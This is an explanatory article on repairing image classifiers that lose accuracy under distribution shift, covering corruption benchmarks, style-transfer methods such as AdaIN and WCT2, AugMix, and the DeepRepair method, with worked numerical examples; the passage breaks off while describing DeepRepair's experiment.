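# Repairing deployed neural networks under distribution shift: style transfer, test-time adaptation and their limits

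## Why deployed networks lose accuracy, and what counts as a repair

Neural network repair means correcting errors in a deployed network without training a new one. These errors usually come from distribution shift, a difference between the data the network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier that identifies road signs almost perfectly in testing may misread many of them in fog. Its output may not reveal these errors, because it returns a label for every image, right or wrong.

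### What training guarantees

An image classifier computes its answer from the pixels using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a program passes a large set of correctly labeled images through the network in small batches. For each batch, the program computes a loss, which measures how bad the predictions are compared with the correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the set, the network classifies most of the images correctly.

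*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes empirical risk from risk. Training lowers the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training images, but the user wants a low risk, which is the expected loss over everything the network might receive. Empirical risk is a good estimate of risk only when the training images are a fair sample of what comes later. Engineers also check the network on test images held out of training, but those images normally come from the same collection, so a test accuracy of 93% only estimates accuracy on more images of the same kind.

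### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label. Let P describe how often images and labels occur together in the training data, and Q how often they occur together in use. Distribution shift means that Q(x, y) ≠ P(x, y). The joint probability can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y). *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, defines the kinds of shift by which factor changes. Suppose engineers have trained a road-sign classifier on clear-weather photographs of city streets.

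Fog causes a covariate shift. The distribution of images in use, Q(x), differs from the training distribution, P(x), while Q(y|x) = P(y|x). Fog makes images paler and lowers their contrast, but a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. (The equality is an idealisation, since thick fog can hide the sign.) The textbook remedy is to retrain with each example weighted by Q(x)/P(x), which engineers can estimate from unlabelled images. This works only if every kind of image that occurs in use had some chance of occurring in training. If the training set contains no foggy images, there are none to weight more heavily, so engineers have to obtain some, synthesise them, or remove the fog from incoming images.

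If the car then leaves the city for the motorway, stop signs become rare and speed limit signs become more common, but each sign looks the same as before. This is label shift, where Q(y) ≠ P(y) but Q(x|y) = P(x|y). When an image is unclear, a classifier trained on city streets will favour the signs that are common there. To correct for this without new labels, engineers solve C·q = μ for the new class frequencies q. Here C is the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class on labelled data, and μ is the average of its predictions in use.

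Finally, the road authority gives an existing sign a new legal meaning. The photographs are the same as before but the correct answer has changed, so Q(x) = P(x) but Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x). This is concept shift, and unlabelled images cannot reveal it. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which all cats become "dogs" and all dogs "cats" overnight, while the incoming pictures stay the same. Repairing the network requires new labels, although if the change is slow, a few more training steps from the existing weights may be enough.

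These definitions are assumptions about the world, and they can overlap. When the image fully determines the label, a new mix of signs also satisfies the definition of covariate shift. The same change in the incoming data can also have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, or a failed database operation may be writing zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The first may call for retraining the model, and the second for fixing the data pipeline. Correct labels would show whether accuracy had fallen, but they arrive months late or never, so a decline can go unnoticed. Similarly, a smeared lens on a road-sign classifier's camera produces images much like those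 taken in fog, but the repair is to clean the lens.

### The corruption benchmarks

To study covariate shift under control, researchers damage clean images by program. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test sets. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. Both apply the same 15 types of corruption:

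- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of every image. The programs imitate familiar causes of damage. Gaussian noise resembles sensor noise in low light, impulse noise resembles bit errors, and the fog program generates a new fog pattern for each image. The correct label doesn't change, so this is covariate shift by construction.

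The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each of the 15 corruption types, one adds up the network's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network. The mCE is the average of these ratios, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later, widely used network, scores 76.7. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet is about 76%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that its accuracy on ImageNet-C is 39.2%. ResNet-50 beats AlexNet on damaged images mainly because it is better on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much accuracy each network loses between clean and damaged images, and by that measure ResNet-50 was slightly worse, with an average loss of 105% of AlexNet's.

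CIFAR-10-C is meant to measure performance on kinds of damage that are new to the network, so researchers are asked not to train on its 15 main corruptions and are given four others for tuning. Repair experiments deliberately break this rule, because a repair starts from failures that have already been collected. A good repair score on CIFAR-10-C therefore shows recovery from a known kind of damage, but is weak evidence about how the network will handle a new kind.

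### How far accuracy falls

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRepair*, who propose a repair that copies the look of failed images onto training images, first measured three networks without any repair. AllConvNet, a plain convolutional network, had about 93% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, about 80% under JPEG compression and about 43% under Gaussian noise. They also counted the misclassified images among the 50,000 for each corruption type, and from those counts one can work out the accuracies of all three networks, averaged over the five severities:

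| Corruption | AllConvNet | DenseNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 90.8% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Fog | 81.6% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| JPEG compression | 79.2% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| Contrast | 65.4% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| Glass blur | 48.8% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 51.1% | 51.9% |
| Mean of all 15 types | 69.3% | 69.2% | 70.0% |

The three networks' average accuracies are within a point of one another, but the networks fail under different corruptions, so an engineer cannot tell from the average what to repair. AllConvNet is the weakest under Gaussian noise and the strongest under JPEG compression and glass blur. Changed brightness lowers its accuracy by about two points, and Gaussian noise lowers it by about fifty.

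In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. They call a shift synthetic if somebody modified existing images to produce it, and natural if the images are unmodified. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The natural test sets included a new collection made by following the original ImageNet procedure, photographs of objects in unusual scenes, and neighbouring video frames. Because a more accurate model tends to do better everywhere, they measured effective robustness, ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)), where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ reach. Models that withstood synthetic damage often had little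 or no advantage on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains on the re-collected photographs were mostly one or two percentage points.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) found evidence more favorable to synthetic tests in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* For networks that label each region of a street scene, mean performance on programmed corruptions correlated strongly with mean performance on photographs taken in real bad weather. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Agnihotri and colleagues compared imitation weather with real weather, whereas the natural shifts in the earlier study came mostly from different ways of gathering pictures. Results on CIFAR-10-C are therefore fair evidence about how a network will handle noise, blur and weather, but poor evidence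 about how it will handle pictures from a new country or pictures framed differently.

The benchmarks are also out of date. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer a shift for models trained on them. Scores on it have levelled off, and to tell current models apart they had to invent six much stranger distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Schneider and colleagues had seen the same effect earlier, when pre-training one architecture on 3.5 billion Instagram images cut its mCE from 66.6 to 51.7. The networks with steep falls in the table were trained on one small, clean collection.

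### Ways to fix a network

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines model fixing as changing a given network so that it correctly handles a set of inputs it gets wrong, either by retraining on better-chosen data or by correcting particular layers or neurons. It finds 36 published methods that fit this definition and excludes new training algorithms, which improve networks in general without diagnosing a fault. *PRUNE* (2025) adds another option, attaching a patch network to the old one. All of these methods repair the network before it goes back into service. The methods that Xiao and Snoek survey work during use and without labels, and may alter the incoming image, the network's normalisation or its weights. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network using a mean and a variance recorded during training, both of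 which can be wrong for foggy images.

| What changes | How | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, then all weights | Add or select images that resemble the failures and continue training | Usually the original training data; labelled failures; hours of computing |
| Selected weights | Find the weights most involved in the failures and compute new values | Labelled failures and some inputs the network gets right |
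| Added parts | Attach a small network that corrects the output near the failures | Labelled failures; access to the network's internals |
| The input | Restore or restyle each image before classification | Unlabelled images; usually a second model, prepared beforehand |
| Normalisation statistics | Replace the recorded mean and variance with those of incoming images | Unlabelled images that share the same shift |
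| Weights during use | Lower a loss that requires no labels, such as the uncertainty of the predictions | Unlabelled images; extra computing at each step |

The data and time available to an operator often determine the choice of repair. A hospital that bought its classifier may never have had the training images, which rules out most methods in the first row. A carmaker may have all the training images but no time to wait for labels. The methods in the last three rows need no labels because they assume that the relation between image and label has not changed, so they cannot help with the road authority's new rule.

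Repair is harder to distinguish from ordinary retraining than the definitions suggest. *RepTran* (2026) describes full retraining as a way to improve overall performance when time and data are ample, and repair as a controlled change when both are limited. DeepRepair counts as a repair because it starts from the deployed weights and a few collected failures. But it then makes up to 500 passes through the whole original training set, which may take nearly as much computation as training from scratch.

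### Repair and healing

Software engineers drew a related distinction, between healing and repair, before anyone applied it to neural networks. Gazzola, Micucci and Mariani (2019) name both in *Automatic Software Repair*, a survey of 108 papers. Yu and colleagues explain that healing detects a failure in a running program and restores normal operation without changing the source code. Repair edits the source code to remove the fault that caused the failure, producing a new version. They classify DeepRepair as repair.

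Researchers use the terms for repair loosely, however. Monperrus (2018), in *Automatic Software Repair*, lists "heal", "fix", "patch" and "recover" among the names for one idea. He instead distinguishes behavioural repair, which modifies a program's code, from state repair, which modifies its state while it runs. He notes that a system can also modify code in running software. This matters for networks, whose weights play the role of source code. Restoring a foggy image before classification is healing in the plain sense, because it leaves the network unchanged. Updating the weights from incoming images also happens at run time, but it is closer to modifying code. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (2024) uses "healing" even more broadly, for any deployed model paired with a mechanism that diagnoses why it has degraded and adjusts its behaviour.

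The practical difference is that engineers can freeze a repaired network, compare it with the source model (the network as first deployed) on held-back images, and withdraw it if it performs poorly. When a network updates its weights in service, there is no such pause for testing, and the running model may differ from the one that passed its tests. For programs, Monperrus separates the check that detects the bug from the check that a fix has introduced no new ones, and a network needs both. The second is harder to satisfy for a network than for most programs, because every image passes through largely the same weights, and a change that corrects errors on the foggy signs can cause errors on some of the clear ones.

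## How style transfer separates the look of an image from what it shows

DeepRepair needs many images that look like the failures and have known labels, but engineers usually have only a few. Style transfer can produce more. It combines a content image and a style image into a third image, which shows the objects of the content image in the colours and textures of the style image. If the content image is a clear photograph of a stop sign and the style image is a foggy photograph that the network misclassified, the result should be a stop sign in fog, and its label is already known. This works only for damage that the method treats as style.

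### Feature maps and the Gram matrix

Style transfer relies on a convolutional network, an image classifier built from small filters. Each filter passes over the image and gives a high value wherever the image matches its pattern, such as a vertical edge or a patch of pale grey. The grid of values from one filter is a feature map, or channel. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they detect larger and more complex patterns. A layer's output can be written as a matrix F, where Fᵢₖ is the value of filter i at position k.

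In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) tested how much of an image a network's feature maps preserve. They fed random noise to VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and adjusted the pixels until the feature maps at one layer matched those of a photograph. They did this by lowering the loss ½ Σ (Fᵢₖ − Pᵢₖ)², where F holds the feature values of the adjusted image and P holds those of the photograph. Matching an early layer recovered the photograph almost perfectly. Matching a late layer recovered the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels, and Gatys and colleagues used these late feature maps to represent content.

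For style they discarded the positions. The Gram matrix of a layer has one entry for each pair of filters:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Entry (i, j) of the Gram matrix G is large if filters i and j respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, shuffling the positions in the same way for every feature map leaves G unchanged. Noise images adjusted to match a picture's Gram matrices had its colours and local textures, but not its layout.

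Gatys and colleagues combined two images by minimising α × (content loss) + β × (style loss), where the style loss is the squared difference between Gram matrices at five layers. They repainted a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, with the houses still in place. They concede that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", since there is usually no image that matches both exactly. The weights set the compromise, and a high β leaves hardly anything of the photograph, so its label would be wrong if the image were used to repair a network.

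Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, explain why the Gram matrix works. They treat an image as a collection of samples, each consisting of the feature values at one position. Matching Gram matrices is then equivalent to reducing the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance between two distributions, with a second-order polynomial kernel. The match is incomplete because, as the review *Neural Style Transfer* (2017) notes, features with quite different means and variances can have the same Gram matrix. With one filter and four positions, the values (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both give G = 16, although the first could be an even haze and the second a single bright spot. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that reversing the sign of every feature also leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

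The separation also depends on the network that supplies the features. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing*, found that VGG-19 transferred colour, texture and brush strokes more faithfully than ResNet, a later design that classifies images more accurately.

### Adaptive instance normalisation

The original method is too slow for repair, because every new image needs hundreds of adjustment steps. Li, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Style Transfer via Feature Transforms*, timed it at 21.2 seconds for a 256 × 256 pixel image. At that rate, 50,000 images would take twelve days. Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) took 0.20 seconds per image, so the same number would take less than three hours.

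Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced the search with a formula. For each channel, let x be the values from the content image and y those from the style image, with mean μ and standard deviation σ taken over all positions:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Suppose a channel responds to pale grey and has four positions. In a clear photograph, its values are x = (17, 3, 11, 9), with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. In a foggy photograph, they are y = (22, 18, 18, 22), with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, because fog makes everything paler and more uniform.

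| Position | Content value | Subtract 10 | Divide by 5 | Multiply by 2, add 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 7 | 1.4 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 3 | −7 | −1.4 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 0.2 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 9 | −1 | −0.2 | 19.6 |

The new values have mean 20 and standard deviation 2, the same as in the foggy photograph. Position 1 is still the palest and position 2 still the darkest, so the result keeps the layout of the clear photograph. It loses the layout of the fog. Position 4 was one of the palest in the foggy photograph but is below average in the result.

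A second network, the decoder, then turns the adjusted feature maps back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained theirs on about 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings, and it can apply styles that were not in its training data.

Huang and Belongie also tested whether means and variances carry style. Instance normalisation, which standardises each channel of each image, was known to train style transfer networks faster than batch normalisation, which standardises over a batch of images. The advantage persisted when all the training images already had the same contrast, but it became much smaller when they already had the same style. Standardising the means and variances therefore removes much of what distinguishes one style from another, not only contrast.

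### Whitening and colouring

AdaIN treats each channel separately, so it ignores which channels rise and fall together. The whitening and colouring transform (WCT), which Li, Fang and colleagues introduced for style transfer, matches these relations too. Its steps are:

1. Compute the feature maps of both images at one layer, and subtract each channel's mean. Call the centred content features X and the centred style features S.
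2. Write the covariance matrix of X as E D Eᵀ, where the columns of E are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix D holds its eigenvalues.
3. Whiten the content features: W = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ X. Every channel of W has variance 1 and no two channels correlate.
4. Write the covariance matrix of S as V Λ Vᵀ in the same way, and colour the whitened features: Z = V Λ^(1/2) Vᵀ W. Z now has the covariance matrix of the style image.
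5. Add the style image's channel means to Z and pass the result to the decoder. To weaken the effect, blend it with the original content features first.

A small example shows how WCT differs from AdaIN. Suppose the content image has two channels, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are uncorrelated. The style image's channels have the same means and standard deviations, but a correlation of 0.8. AdaIN changes nothing, because the means and standard deviations already match. WCT turns the content channels into (1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34) and (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34), which have a correlation of 0.8. If one channel responded to pale grey and the other to smooth surfaces, they would now tend to respond together, as they do in fog.

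When Li, Fang and colleagues decoded whitened features without colouring them, the large structures of the picture remained, but the brush strokes of *The Starry Night* were gone. They call AdaIN a "sub-optimal approximation" of WCT. WCT is designed to match covariances, so, as expected, its results came closer to the style image's covariances than AdaIN's did. In a vote among five methods, 80 people chose WCT 30.3% of the time and AdaIN 24.9%. *Wasserstein Style Transfer* (2019) shows that both methods approximate optimal transport, which moves one distribution of features onto another with the least total movement.

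The whitening and colouring transform (WCT) must be applied to feature maps to transfer more than colour. *Robust Differentiable SVD* (2021) notes that applying WCT directly to red, green and blue pixel values transfers only the colours.

### WCT2 and the preservation of edges

WCT was made for artistic images, and it often bends straight lines and smears fine structures. A repair cannot tolerate much of this, because the restyled image inherits the label of the content image. A speed limit sign for 30 differs from one for 80 by a few curved edges. If the transfer distorts them, the network trains on a wrong label. DeepRepair therefore uses a photorealistic variant, WCT2, from Yoo, Uh and colleagues (2019), in *Photorealistic Style Transfer via Wavelet Transforms*. (Even perfect edges do not protect a label that depends on colour or texture.)

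Yoo and colleagues trace the distortion to pooling, the step by which a network shrinks its feature maps between layers. VGG-19 uses max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block and discards the other three. A block with the rows (9, 1) and (9, 1) contains a vertical edge, and a block of four nines is flat, but both become 9, so a decoder cannot reconstruct the original block from that value. PhotoWCT, an earlier photorealistic method, also records where the largest value was, but the other three values are still missing.

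WCT2 replaces max-pooling with Haar wavelet pooling, which computes four numbers from each block and loses nothing. For a block with the rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

- the smooth part, LL = (a + b + c + d) / 2
- the left-right difference, (−a + b − c + d) / 2
- the top-bottom difference, (−a − b + c + d) / 2
- the diagonal difference, (a − b − c + d) / 2

The block with the edge gives 10, −8, 0 and 0, and the flat block gives 18, 0, 0 and 0. The original values can be recovered from these numbers. In the block with the edge, a is (10 + 8)/2 = 9 and b is (10 − 8)/2 = 1. Only LL goes to the next layer of the encoder. The three differences, which hold the edges, skip to the matching layer of the decoder, where wavelet unpooling recombines the parts.

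WCT2 applies whitening and colouring at four successive scales in a single pass. For their reported results, Yoo and colleagues restyled only the smooth parts. In one example, this left the borders of a building's windows unchanged, while restyling all four parts changed the whole building. The exact inverse covers only the pooling, so a trained decoder still has to undo the convolutions. The reported version also uses a learned combination of the parts instead of a plain sum, which gave clearer images but sacrificed some of what Yoo and colleagues call "theoretical correctness".

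In a user study, 41 people compared WCT2 with PhotoWCT and an older optimisation method on 40 pairs of large photographs. They judged WCT2 to have the fewest artefacts in 69% of answers and preferred its result in 62%. WCT2 took 4.7 seconds to process an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, while the optimisation method took over an hour. WCT2 also used maps of the regions in each image so that, for example, sky took its style from sky. Inaccurate maps visibly spoiled the results.

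The CIFAR-10 images that DeepRepair restyles are 32 × 32 pixels. At that size, the deepest layer that WCT2 transforms has 512 channels but only 4 × 4 positions, far too few to estimate the covariances of the channels. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) enlarged such images to 224 pixels before applying AdaIN and shrank them afterwards, because this improved the stylisation. Yu and colleagues list no settings for WCT2, so it is unclear whether they also enlarged the images, or whether they restyled only the smooth parts.

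### Which corruptions count as style

This method can transfer a corruption from one image to another if the corruption changes the feature statistics in much the same way everywhere and doesn't depend on the edges. The expectations below are inferred from the design of WCT2 with only the smooth parts restyled, rather than measured.

| Corruption | What it does to the image | Expected transfer |
|---|---|---|
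| Brightness, contrast | Shifts or scales all values alike | Good |
| Fog | Pales the image and lowers contrast, in a cloudy pattern | Good for the haze, poor for the pattern |
| Snow, frost | Lays flakes or ice over the image | Partial: the overall colour more than the flakes |
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | Changes pixels at random | Uncertain |
| JPEG compression | Adds faint block borders and ripples | Uncertain |
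| Defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur | Weakens or smears edges | Doubtful |
| Pixelation | Replaces detail with flat blocks | Doubtful |
| Elastic distortion | Moves parts of the image | Doubtful |

Style transfer may not copy blur well, because blur consists largely of missing edges. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) classes fog, haze and contrast as low-frequency corruptions, which affect broad areas, whereas blur weakens high-frequency features such as edges. WCT2 keeps the content image's edges instead of restyling them, so a sharp photograph restyled after a blurred one should stay fairly sharp. Style transfer fails to copy elastic distortion because the statistics it copies ignore position and hardly change when parts of a picture move.

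Noise is harder to predict. Its statistics are the same everywhere, so it is a texture and therefore counts as style under the Gram matrix definition. But AdaIN and WCT apply the same formula at every position, so two positions with identical features remain identical afterwards. Both methods can amplify grain already in a photograph, but in a perfectly even sky, any new grain would have to come from the decoder.

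The published examples tend to be easy cases. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a picture of a dog restyled after three failed images, one too bright, one low in contrast and one foggy. But even haze may not be purely style. *DILIE* (2020) reports that haze remained in the output when WCT2 restyled a hazy photograph after a haze-free one. DeepRepair works in the opposite direction, but the result suggests that WCT2 keeps part of the haze as content.

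There is independent evidence that corruptions alter feature statistics. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats corruption as a style shift. Re-estimating only the normalisation statistics raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 9.5 points, to 48.7%. Schneider and colleagues found that within each group of corruptions, including blur, a network's error rises with the size of the shift in these statistics. But statistics alone are not always enough to recreate a corruption. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), researchers trained a network on images with added noise that had the same frequency statistics as fog, and its accuracy on benchmark fog images fell.

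It is tempting to judge the transfer by how well a repaired network performs, but training on restyled images helps even if the styles have nothing to do with the damage. Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, trained networks on photographs together with copies that AdaIN had restyled after paintings. They then measured accuracy on the standard corruptions for two tasks, recognising materials and recognising objects:

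| Corruption group | Materials: photographs only | Materials: with restyled copies | Objects: photographs only | Objects: with restyled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 43.7% | 47.3% | 62.6% | 70.2% |
| Blur | 58.8% | 65.1% | 72.8% | 81.2% |
| Weather | 55.3% | 61.8% | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Digital | 61.2% | 61.4% | 86.3% | 89.3% |

Accuracy under blur rose by six to eight points, though the style images were ordinary paintings. Using other photographs as style images also helped, and Lin and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of the style images. Siedel and colleagues found that restyling images to look like paintings also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, from 48.8% to 62.3%.

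Some of the accuracy gained through style transfer can come from artefacts that people cannot see. Lin and colleagues used another style transfer method, which learns the styles of particular artists, to raise accuracy on noisy pictures of materials from 43.7% to 61.9%. Accuracy fell to 45.8% when they filtered the highest frequencies out of the restyled images, although the filtered images looked the same at a glance.

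DeepRepair's results do not follow the expected pattern either. On AllConvNet, it corrected the largest share of failures for defocus blur and the smallest for contrast. A direct test would apply the style of a blurred photograph to a clean one and compare the result with the same clean photograph put through the blur program. Yu and colleagues report no such comparison, so their repair scores don't show how much of the improvement came from copying the damage and how much from training on more varied images.

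## How DeepRepair turns failed images into new training data

DeepRepair repairs an image classifier that misclassifies images damaged in ways nobody has identified. Yu and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2020, and *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* published it in 2021. The method takes a small number of images that the deployed network misclassified, applies their style to training images, and continues training the network on the restyled images.

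### Why the failures are not enough on their own

Suppose a road-sign classifier has misread 1,000 photographs that are all damaged in a similar way. The simplest repair is to label these photographs correctly and train on them, but a network with millions of weights can more or less memorize 1,000 images without getting better at others like them. In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, Ren, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 1,000 failures alone. It then correctly classified only 13.7% of other failures with the same damage, while random guessing among the ten classes would have given about 10%.

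Yu and colleagues assume that the engineers can see the damage in the failed photographs but don't know what caused it, so they can't write a program that reproduces it in the training images. The repaired network must also remain accurate on clear photographs, which are probably most of what it receives.

Another option is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to make them more varied. It requires no failed images and no knowledge of the damage. DeepRepair adds style transfer to one such method, AugMix.

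### AugMix

Networks tend to memorise the particular damage they are trained on. A network trained on one kind of blur may do no better on another. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore tried to make the alterations as varied as possible while keeping the picture recognisable. For each training image, AugMix works as follows:

1. Apply between one and three simple operations in sequence, chosen at random. They include rotating, shearing or shifting the image, stretching its contrast automatically, reducing the number of colour levels, and inverting the brightest pixels. Call this sequence a chain.
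2. Build three chains, each starting from the original image.
3. Average the three results with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which are positive and sum to 1. These come from a Dirichlet distribution.
4. Blend the average with the original image, using a random number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.

The new image is m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃), where x is the original image and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the results of the chains. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100 and the chains change it to 180, 160 and 200. With weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 178. With m = 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 178 = 146.8. By default, all values of m are equally likely, so on average half of the new image is the original. Blending in the original keeps the picture recognisable, because several strong operations in a row can otherwise make it stop looking like a photograph.

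AugMix produces two altered versions of each image and trains the network with the loss

L(p, y) + λ·JS(p; p₁; p₂)

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities the network gives for the original and the two altered versions, and y is the correct label. L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree, and λ sets its weight. JS is the mean distance of the three predictions from their average, M, where distance is measured with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL.

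Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 and 0.3 on the altered versions. The average is 0.6. The three distances are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, so JS is 0.137. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The network can lower the loss by giving "stop sign" a higher probability on the third image.

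This loss uses the label only for the original image. The network learns to classify the altered images like the original, so it learns their labels indirectly. An alteration that changes what the picture shows will still mislead the network.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that resembles one of the benchmark corruptions, such as changes of brightness and sharpness, and added no noise or blur. The networks therefore met the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C for the first time in testing. The average error rates on CIFAR-10-C were:

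| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 30.8% | 24.6% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet | 30.7% | 24.6% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 26.9% | 22.3% | 11.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of AugMix contributes on WideResNet. Using a single random chain of augmentations per image lowered the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Averaging several chains lowered it to 13.1% without the JS consistency term and 11.2% with it, so most of the improvement came from varying the augmentations.

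AugMix also made the networks better calibrated. A well-calibrated network is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. On CIFAR-10-C, AllConvNet's typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21.2 to 5.2 percentage points.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already combined AugMix with style transfer, though not for repair. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and on copies restyled in ways unrelated to the corruptions. AugMix alone lowered the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, and adding the restyled copies lowered it further to 64.9. But the copies also raised the error on clean photographs from 22.4% to 25.2%. DeepRepair instead takes its styles from the failed images, so we need to know how much that choice helps.

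### What DeepRepair adds

DeepRepair changes where each chain begins. Its steps are:

1. Sort the collected failures into five clusters with k-means. This algorithm places five centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle.
2. Draw a reference image from the clusters.
3. Take a clean training image and apply the style of the reference image to it with WCT2, the edge-preserving method of style transfer. This is the first operation in the chain.
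4. Apply ordinary operations, such as a rotation or a shift, as the second and third.
5. Average the chains and blend the result with the clean image, as in AugMix.
6. Make a second altered image in the same way, compute the cross-entropy and the consistency term, and adjust the network's weights.

Yu and colleagues restrict the later operations to ordinary ones partly because style transfer is much slower. The method still requires a lot of computation. If every chain needs a fresh transfer, two altered images with three chains each require six transfers per training image, or 300,000 for a single pass through CIFAR-10's training set.

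The clusters are meant to ensure that the reference images cover the different looks among the failures. Within a cluster, an image's sampling weight is 1 minus its share of the images' total distance from the centre, so images farther out get lower weights. With 1,000 failures and five clusters, an average cluster has 200 images, and the average share is 1/200, or 0.005. An image at the centre gets a weight of 1, one at the average distance gets 0.995, and one at twice that distance gets 0.99.

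These weights differ by only about 1%. They also sum to about 199, so the formula as printed gives probabilities only after each weight is divided by that sum. The image at the centre then has a 0.503% chance of selection and the distant one 0.497%, which in practice is the same as drawing at random within the cluster. Clustering matters mainly because it gives each cluster an equal chance of being drawn from. If 40 of the 1,000 failures form one of five clusters, an equal draw from the clusters would use one of those 40 images 20% of the time, compared with 4% for a plain random draw.

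The blending also affects which kinds of damage reach the network. Suppose the three chains have equal weights and m is 0.5. A pale haze shared by all three chains keeps half its strength in the final image. If each chain has its own random noise, the three patterns partly cancel and keep only about 29% of their strength. On this reasoning, DeepRepair should copy haze better than noise, even if WCT2 could copy both equally well.

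The printed algorithm uses the failures' style to guide the repair, but it ignores their labels and trains only on the original training images. Few-shot guided mix, the related method from Ren and colleagues, does train on the labelled failures. DeepRepair still needs someone to identify which images are failures, which usually means knowing their correct labels. Yu and colleagues found that AllConvNet misclassified 9,207 of 50,000 foggy images. At that rate, an engineer would have to check about 5,400 foggy images to collect 1,000 failures.

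### The experiment

Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on CIFAR-10, using AllConvNet, DenseNet and WideResNet. For each of the 15 standard corruptions, they ran the source model on 50,000 corrupted test images (10,000 pictures at five severities). They randomly picked 1,000 of the misclassified images as collected failures and held back the rest, the residual failures, for testing. The residual sets ranged from 3,614 images for AllConvNet under brightness changes to 27,218 for the same network under Gaussian noise.

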